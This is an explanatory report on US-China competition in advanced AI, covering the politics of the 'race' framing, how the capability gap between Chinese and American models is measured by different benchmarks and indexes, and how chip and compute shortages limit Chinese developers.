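# Competition with China over advanced AI: the evidence, the risks and the Western case for staying ahead

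## What do people mean by an AI race between the West and China?

"The AI race" usually means the competition between the United States and China to build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The phrase comes up mostly in American politics, where both parties use it. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects many such statements. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). According to Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, people usually assume that other countries will go on relying on what one of the two superpowers supplies.

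Politicians use the phrase to argue as well as to describe. Announcing a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and spare AI developers European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this as the phrase's main use in Washington, where it makes any rule for AI companies look like a handicap in a contest with a foreign power.

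### Terms and actors

The models at issue are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Compute is the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running a model. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after of these chips. Export controls are the US government's limits on selling such chips, and the machines that make them, to China.

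OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but keep the weights private. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. These are called open-weight models, though newspapers often say "open source". Distillation means putting questions to one model, sometimes millions of them, and training another, usually weaker, model on the replies. American laboratories accuse several Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed them.

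The American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, and their origins vary. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu or Knowledge Atlas, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is a Beijing start-up. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, has the Qwen family, and ByteDance, known abroad for TikTok, has the Doubao assistant and a video generator, Seedance. Even a food-delivery company, Meituan, released a model in June 2026 that reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within the month. Gul infers that one or two failures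 would not remove China from the frontier, and that outsiders will keep being surprised.

The American and Chinese governments are making different bets, according to *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), from JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre. The US is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China that cheap, good-enough models in wide use will count for more. American reasoning has also changed between presidents. The Biden administration thought that AGI was possible and that the outcome would be irreversible if China got there first, so it leaned towards denying China the means to build it. The Trump administration gives more weight to commercial leadership, though it still fears losing. In the summer of 2026 Trump told reporters that restrictions on American models must not go so far that "all of a sudden, we come in second to China" (Los Angeles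 Times, *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'*, 2026).

### Five dates

- 2017: The Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with 2030 as the target year for becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation.
- 2022: The Biden administration introduced the first broad controls on selling advanced AI chips to China.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, which came near the best American models at lower cost. Investors took about $1 trillion off the value of US technology shares.
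- July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of model capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest American laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace.

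R1 looked like a one-off at the time. But by the summer of 2026 the Los Angeles Times had counted five strong Chinese releases in eight weeks, and the Beijing analyst Poe Zhao told the paper that China now seemed to have a repeatable system for producing models near the frontier. By mid-September, however, Kimi K3 had slipped to ninth in the same ranking, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

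### Four contests under one name

People use "the race" to mean several contests with different leaders, which causes a good deal of confusion. Chatham House distinguishes a race to the frontier from races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, separates races in efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. The four contests that matter most for judging Western policy are over the best models, adoption across the economy, world market share and military use.

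When American executives speak of the race, they usually mean the race to build the best models and, ultimately, AGI. The United States has the advantage in money and chips. According to a second Brookings commentary, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion on AI in 2026, whereas Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese spenders, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. Some observers doubt that China is the main opponent in this race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

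Analysts also disagree about whether the race has a finish line. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that AI is "first-past-the-post" between the United States and China, while everyone else can get by on models a few months old. Arbel and Tokson see no finish line for anyone, because methods leak through publications, departing staff, distillation and espionage, and the leader's success shows followers which approach works. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and said little about how it had built it. DeepSeek had its own four months later. The two positions differ mainly over self-improvement. If AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up the development of their successors, a small lead could compound. Arbel and Tokson accept that possibility but expect shortages of hardware and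 electricity, along with diminishing returns, to let the follower catch up.

Adoption is a slower race, and it may matter more. The historical argument for this comes from the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7% in Russia, which did not. Military power followed economic growth. On this view, the winner is whoever gets AI into factories, hospitals and laboratories. Chinese policy emphasises adoption through the "AI Plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, education, health care and research. Chinese firms are also moving quickly with robots, cars and phones that can operate apps for their owners.

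World market share depends largely on price. In one test by Artificial Analysis, a complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Downloads are a weak measure of commercial success, since the models are free and most of the best American ones are not available there, but they do show which models developers outside the two countries are building on.

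Military use of AI can advance separately from the development of frontier models. Späth reports that the Pentagon's Maven system, running on Anthropic's Claude and software from the data company Palantir, helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. In Ukraine, which has no frontier laboratory, drones that steer themselves through Russian jamming have raised strike success from as low as 20% to as high as 80%, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. A country with several frontier laboratories can still be slow to equip its forces. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that impede the rapid change the Pentagon wants.

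A policy that helps in one of these contests can hurt in another. Export controls protect the American lead in compute, but companies that lobby against them point out that lost sales abroad reduce the revenue that funds the next generation of technology.

### Is it an arms race?

Most scholars do not consider competition over AI an arms race, at least for AI as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they generally agree on this, mainly because AI has uses throughout the economy, while a missile has only one use. CEPA adds that the leading AI companies seek profit and do not build weapons, but this argument has become weaker since Claude began helping to select military targets.

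Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied a stricter test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivalry between two or more comparable powers causes abnormal growth in their military spending at the same time. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and in an arms race it exceeds 10%. Spending on military AI fell far short of that test. One estimate put this spending at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the US defence budget, and in October 2025 Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was still roughly 1%. He preferred to call the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever armed forces learn to use the technology well.

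Those figures are now out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its office for autonomous systems, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense (2026) calculated the increase as 24,070%. The whole defence request, at $1.5 trillion, was 42% above the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Growth on that scale would easily meet the American half of Wallace's test. It does not settle the matter, because the money has only been requested, the definition also requires a matching surge in China, and the United States had gone to war with Iran only weeks earlier, so rivalry with Beijing may explain only part of the sum. Even if all the autonomy office's money counted as AI spending, it would be under 4% of the whole defence request.

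Scholars are readier to accept the term for particular military uses. Scharre himself warns of an "arms race in speed". If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions because they are faster, the other has to do the same or lose, even if it trusts the machines less, and the resulting wars may escalate before a human can intervene. Stock markets have already had similar "flash crashes" among trading algorithms, but exchanges can halt trading and armies have no equivalent. International-relations scholars call the underlying pattern a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe, and they respond in kind. This can happen without abnormal budgets and even if neither side wants a race.

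### What China can do, what it intends, and what would follow

The usual Western case for staying ahead is that China is close behind and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. This case rests on separate judgements, and evidence for one does little to support the others. A benchmark score, for instance, is not evidence of Beijing's plans.

Capability is the easiest of the three to study, but it is still hard to measure. Governments and companies on both sides gain nothing by disclosing their progress or difficulties, so the state of the competition tends to become visible only when a model such as R1 is released. Early impressions of a new model can also mislead. In August 2026 the Los Angeles Times wrote that Alibaba's latest Qwen appeared to match or exceed Anthropic's best model, but in September Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University still saw a gap, though a "narrow and fragile" one.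 Distillation makes capability harder to judge, because a model that owes part of its ability to an American one is poor evidence of what its makers could do alone. How much distillation explains is disputed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought Kimi K3 was too good for distillation to account for it, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

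Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Chan reaches a similar view, noting that Chinese companies talk about AGI less than American ones do, although DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, are exceptions. The ambitions of two company leaders are not state policy, and published plans may not reveal all of that policy. Intentions can also change in response to the other side's actions. Arbel and Tokson worry that American talk of a race, and the spending that goes with it, could persuade Beijing that it is in one.

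The consequences of a Chinese lead are the most speculative part of the debate, since no country has yet held a decisive lead in AI. Some writers believe that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world. Others expect rivals to copy any advance within months, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would leave the nuclear balance unchanged and mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* says that no government or company in the contest has a clear idea of what winning would look like. A lead of a few months is worth almost any sacrifice if it could bring world dominance, but rather little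 if rivals would soon catch up, so two people can agree on how far behind China is and still want opposite policies.

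## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is the gap measured?

Stanford University estimated that by March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one, according to the Fortune article *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). Two weeks after that article, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the government body that tests AI models, put the best Chinese model it had tested eight months behind.

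Both figures can be right. A percentage compares two scores on the same day, while a lag in months is the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Suppose the top American score on a test rises from 90 to 93 over eight months. A Chinese model that scores 90 at the end of that period is about 3% behind and also eight months behind. The choice of test matters even more than the choice of unit, because Chinese models nearly match American ones on some kinds of task and fall far short on others.

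### Percentages and popularity

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, enough to win about 56% of votes between the two. In May 2023, the American lead was about 300 points, enough to win roughly 85%.

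The percentage itself means very little, though, because chess-style ratings have no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the 2.7% gap would become almost 9%. A lead in the hardest work, such as finding a flaw in a large program, also hardly shows up in the ratings, because most visitors ask questions that both models can answer and find it easier to judge an answer's clarity and layout than its correctness.

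Another much-quoted estimate, from Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, put the Chinese shortfall at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap was around 3% by October, the lowest on record. (China Daily is state-owned, but the figure is Bloomberg's.) Percentage gaps in test scores shrink as both sides approach full marks, and small gaps are hard to tell from noise. Scores can also depend on the prompt. In the maths tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

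### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. To combine the results it used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If many students sit many questions, a statistician can estimate from the pattern of right and wrong answers both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the models as students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

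p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. It approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as ability falls below it. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. One number can therefore describe a model's lead on both easy and hard tasks.

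CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 18. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. But on an easy task that DeepSeek solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99.8% of the time, so the same difference in ability barely shows in the scores.

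CAISI converts the gap from points to months by finding when American models were at DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The two results imply that the best American models gained roughly 460 points in eight months, which means their odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.4 each month.

The scores on the individual tests show where the lead comes from.

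| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 74% |
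| SMT 2025 | Competition maths | 99% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | 96% | 96% |

The gap averages 35 percentage points on hacking, program translation and abstract puzzles, but 4 points on the other six benchmarks. Anyone who saw only those six could reasonably conclude that China had nearly caught up.

A single ability score therefore depends heavily on the weights. CAISI weighted five fields equally, but two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each among the nine. Those two tests both showed very large gaps and made up 40% of the result. A suite with more maths would have produced a shorter lag. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true of a model that matches the best at maths but is less than half as good at hacking.

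### Who chooses the tests

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. The disagreement is almost entirely about which tests to run, since CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek when it repeated one of the company's tests, GPQA-Diamond. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench.

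Developers have a reason to publish results from the tests on which their models do well. Public benchmark questions also tend to end up in training data, so a model may have seen the answers, and developers can tune a model to a well-known test without making it much better at anything else. Old tests also become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. On the SMT maths test, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Anthropic's far stronger Mythos Preview scored 95%, a difference within the margin of error. But on PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80%, nearly twice GLM-5.2's score.

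PortBench is private, which protects it from leaks but prevents outsiders from checking it. Some critics therefore doubt CAISI's neutrality. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that Artificial Analysis' index showed a roughly constant gap while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. In the same weeks, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 60 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52, which looks much closer than 14 to 1. A commenter in an online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, gave the uncharitable reading that the US government is reporting that US models do best on tests only it can run.

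That reading fits PortBench, but little else. The commenter also counted the hacking benchmark as private, whereas CAISI describes it as public. The abstract puzzles belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government, and CAISI itself put together the three maths tests, on which the gap nearly disappears. CAISI says that it committed to its suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks based on results. Committing in advance rules out dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well, but it doesn't show that the suite was balanced to begin with, and nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench.

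Artificial Analysis, a private company, has since provided better evidence that CAISI was right about the effect of test choice. On 28 October 2026 it rebuilt its index so that 60% of the weight fell on private tests or tests with hidden answers, and gave more weight to long practical tasks. Under the old version, the strongest open model trailed the leader by 3 points, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Under the new one, it trailed by 12. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose release had brought Bloomberg's measure of the gap down to 3% only weeks before, scored 32 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

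Chinese models were competitive on parts of the new index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. V4.1 Flash also beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a test in which maintainers of open-source projects judge whether they would accept a model's code. So leaked questions do not fully explain Chinese models' scores on public tests, although those scores do overstate the models' ability overall.

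### Epoch's index and the British cyber tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has the longest-running measure. Its Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, but it combines results from many benchmarks and does not need every model to have taken every test. For each benchmark, it estimates a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. A benchmark that barely distinguishes strong models from one another therefore has less influence on those models' scores.

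Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. These estimates are imprecise. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It therefore trailed by 5 to 8.5 months, depending on when the frontier is taken to have passed 151.6. Its score is also uncertain, with an interval from 148 to 159, which includes the central estimate for GPT-5.5.

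Epoch has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open models have been an average of four months behind. This doesn't directly measure the gap between countries, but nearly all the best open models are Chinese. Over the same period the gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months. Progress comes in jumps, so a given gap in ability doesn't always correspond to the same number of months.

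Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the same kind of comparison for hacking alone in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

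Chinese developers may have caught up on individual skills sooner than on combining them, which would explain why the lag is longer on longer tasks. AISI is cautious about this because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or planning. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data and was not limited to hacking, estimated a lag of four to eight months.

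CAISI's own figures moved the same way that summer. In July it found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI would have had little reason to publish that if it were determined to show China falling behind. British and American testers, using different tasks, had also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

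### Kimi K3 and the lead that vanished

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which immediately ranked first in Arena's front-end coding table, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

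Front-end coding means building the part of a website that visitors see, and Arena's voters judge the result by looking at it. K3 was the best model in the world at this. It also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful for AI research. But Moonshot said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks the company published.

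In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) noted that those 35 benchmarks included no serious mathematics and nothing on hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, while 24 of them tested vision or agentic work. Outside testers soon tested some of the missing areas. K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, and performed significantly below the newest American models in a joint British and American test of hacking.

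scaling01 then worked out K3's lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index of the time it was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index it was between 4.4 and 5.3. More than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index went to agentic tasks and short coding problems, the areas in which Moonshot had done best, and the index took no account of how hard each benchmark was. Epoch's is the better guide to general ability for those reasons, though as scaling01 says, the other one tracks everyday usefulness fairly well.

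Other commentators' views were closer to Epoch's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated a lag of at least four months, with a median guess of six, and noted that K3 ran at maximum effort for all its scores, usually with far more computation than Fable or Sol used on similar tests. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the results on FrontierMath and hacking are consistent with his suspicion.

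### Unreleased models and future dates

Nearly all these estimates date a model from its public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, possibly in an earlier version, from 24 February 2026. The company launched it to a limited group on 7 April and released Fable 5, which is about as capable, in June. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 would be three and a half months further behind if counted from February instead of June. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, reports evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, and adds about two months to the American lead to allow for this. The two months are a personal estimate, but it is hard to dispute that the lead should be adjusted upward.

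All the lags given so far measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. People who worry about a particular capability usually want to know how long China will take to reach the level American models have today. The backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader improved in the past and the forward-looking one on how fast the follower will improve, so the two can differ widely if the leader has just made a big jump. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, although K3 was then only about five months behind on the backward-looking measure. The projection's margin of error ran from about 9 to 14 months, and extrapolating from Moonshot's or Z.ai's own progress gave a little under 9 months.

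It is easy to mistake how far Chinese models lag for a forecast of when they will match today's American models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, for instance, says that the best Chinese models match American models from six and a half months ago, then tells readers that whatever worries them about the best American AI today should be expected from China in about six months. That follows only if Chinese developers match the recent pace of American developers.

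### Is the gap widening?

Most estimates of the gap from late 2026 are longer than those from the summer. In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, Tom's Hardware reported. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's data to compare hacking ability and found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. ChinaTalk's overall estimate for December is also 6 to 7 months, but it relies on Epoch's long-run average rather than a new measurement.

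| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 10 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, overall | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| September 2026 | Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models | 4 |
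| November 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware on 27 November, goes further and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. That number is a forecast of what might happen if American companies stop distillation. The article also wrongly presents Barry's finding about hacking as a gap in general intelligence.

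The Artificial Analysis scores in the same article are more informative. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. A month earlier, on the new version of the index, the leading models on each side had scored 58 and 46. The gap therefore grew from 12 points to 18 on essentially the same tests, and this time the new scoring can't explain the change. But one month is weak evidence, since it may include one side's new release and miss the other's, and Kimi K3 reversed the apparent trend in a day.

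The gap probably narrowed during the first half of 2026 and has widened again since the summer. The best estimate for December is six or seven months by public release, or eight to nine with ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models. Both figures are well within the range that Epoch has recorded since 2023. But a lag of the same length now means a somewhat larger difference in ability, because the months have become, in thezvi's word, "denser". On Epoch's index, OpenAI's models gained about 0.8 points a month between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 1 point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

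## How much do chips, talent and power limit Chinese AI?

Most explanations of why Chinese models trail American ones start with chips, and Chinese developers agree. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit at Tsinghua University that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between the two countries' models may be widening. Chinese developers might hope such complaints will bring them subsidies or looser American rules, but their American rivals give much the same account.

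### Why compute comes first

Experiments take the largest share of a laboratory's compute, ahead of training and running models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips can therefore train one excellent model if it uses less compute for everything else. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, the RAND researcher Lennart Heim compares such a laboratory to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can build a flagship product but can't make many copies or try out many alternatives. On this view, a chip shortage limits the number of people who can use a country's best model more than it limits the model's quality. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. They didn't, so the shortage probably holds back the best models more than he thought.

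Clever researchers can make up for some of the shortage of compute, and DeepSeek's have found several ways to get more out of each chip. But Epoch AI doubts that ingenuity can offset a tenfold shortage. Researchers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and some of the best ideas save more compute the larger the model is, so the laboratory with more compute gains more from them. Copying also helps both sides, especially when Chinese laboratories publish their models and methods. Even a laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. Epoch admits that its evidence is limited and that a big algorithmic breakthrough could overturn its conclusion.

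### DeepSeek's $6 million

DeepSeek's R1 is the usual counterexample. According to 80,000 Hours, the company claimed to have trained it for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion.

The two figures must measure different things. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the training would take about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek's figure is therefore believable as the cost of the final training run, but it leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the experiments that showed the company what to train. The $1.6 billion would pay for almost 300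 such runs, so it makes sense only as an estimate of DeepSeek's total spending, including chips.

R1 was still an efficient model. Epoch guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much computation, though it calls this speculative. But R1 doesn't show that a company can manage without chips, because DeepSeek had bought a large number of them just before the American controls took effect, according to the AI Futures Project.

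### How big is the American advantage?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what those Chinese laboratories rent abroad. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both rely on this figure, although 80,000 Hours presents it as a ratio between the two countries.

National totals give a much smaller number. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. A Federal Reserve analysis in October 2025 put the shares at 74% and 14%, according to Just Security. Heim estimated a ratio of about 10 to 1 for 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) forecasts that the American advantage would be 11 to 1 if Washington tightened its restrictions.

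The compute ratio between laboratories is larger than the ratio between countries because each Chinese developer has only a small share of China's small total. In 2024 Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, though not all of it was used for AI, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that even the five best-resourced American laboratories together probably had less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025.

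For building the best model, the compute gap between leading laboratories matters more than the gap between countries, and Beijing could narrow it without acquiring more chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools two-thirds of its compute in one national project, which then has 10% of the world's supply, compared with 15 to 20% for the leading American company. The American advantage would fall from about 16-fold to 1.5- to 2-fold.

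### Converting compute into months

A ratio of chips becomes a lead in time if one knows how fast the leader is moving. The usual measure is "effective compute". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it as the physical compute that goes into training, multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and that the follower knows the same methods but has only 1/R of the leader's chips. The follower is now where the leader was when the leader's effective compute was R times smaller. Therefore:

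lead in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

The Institute for Progress estimates that China would be about 13 months behind on compute alone. A 16-fold advantage (R = 16) gives that lead if g = 13, since 12 × 2.77 / 2.56 is about 13. The 13-fold growth rate is only implied by the estimate, not stated in it.

Growth of 13-fold a year is at least plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If each dollar bought the same amount of compute as before, better methods would have to contribute another factor of 4.3 to reach 13. They would have to contribute less if each dollar bought more compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which implies slower growth of between 3-fold and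 10-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead with 5 times the compute | With 11 times | With 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 13.9 months | 20.8 months | 24.0 months |
| 6-fold | 10.8 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| 10-fold | 8.4 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| 13-fold | 7.5 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| 20-fold | 6.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 |

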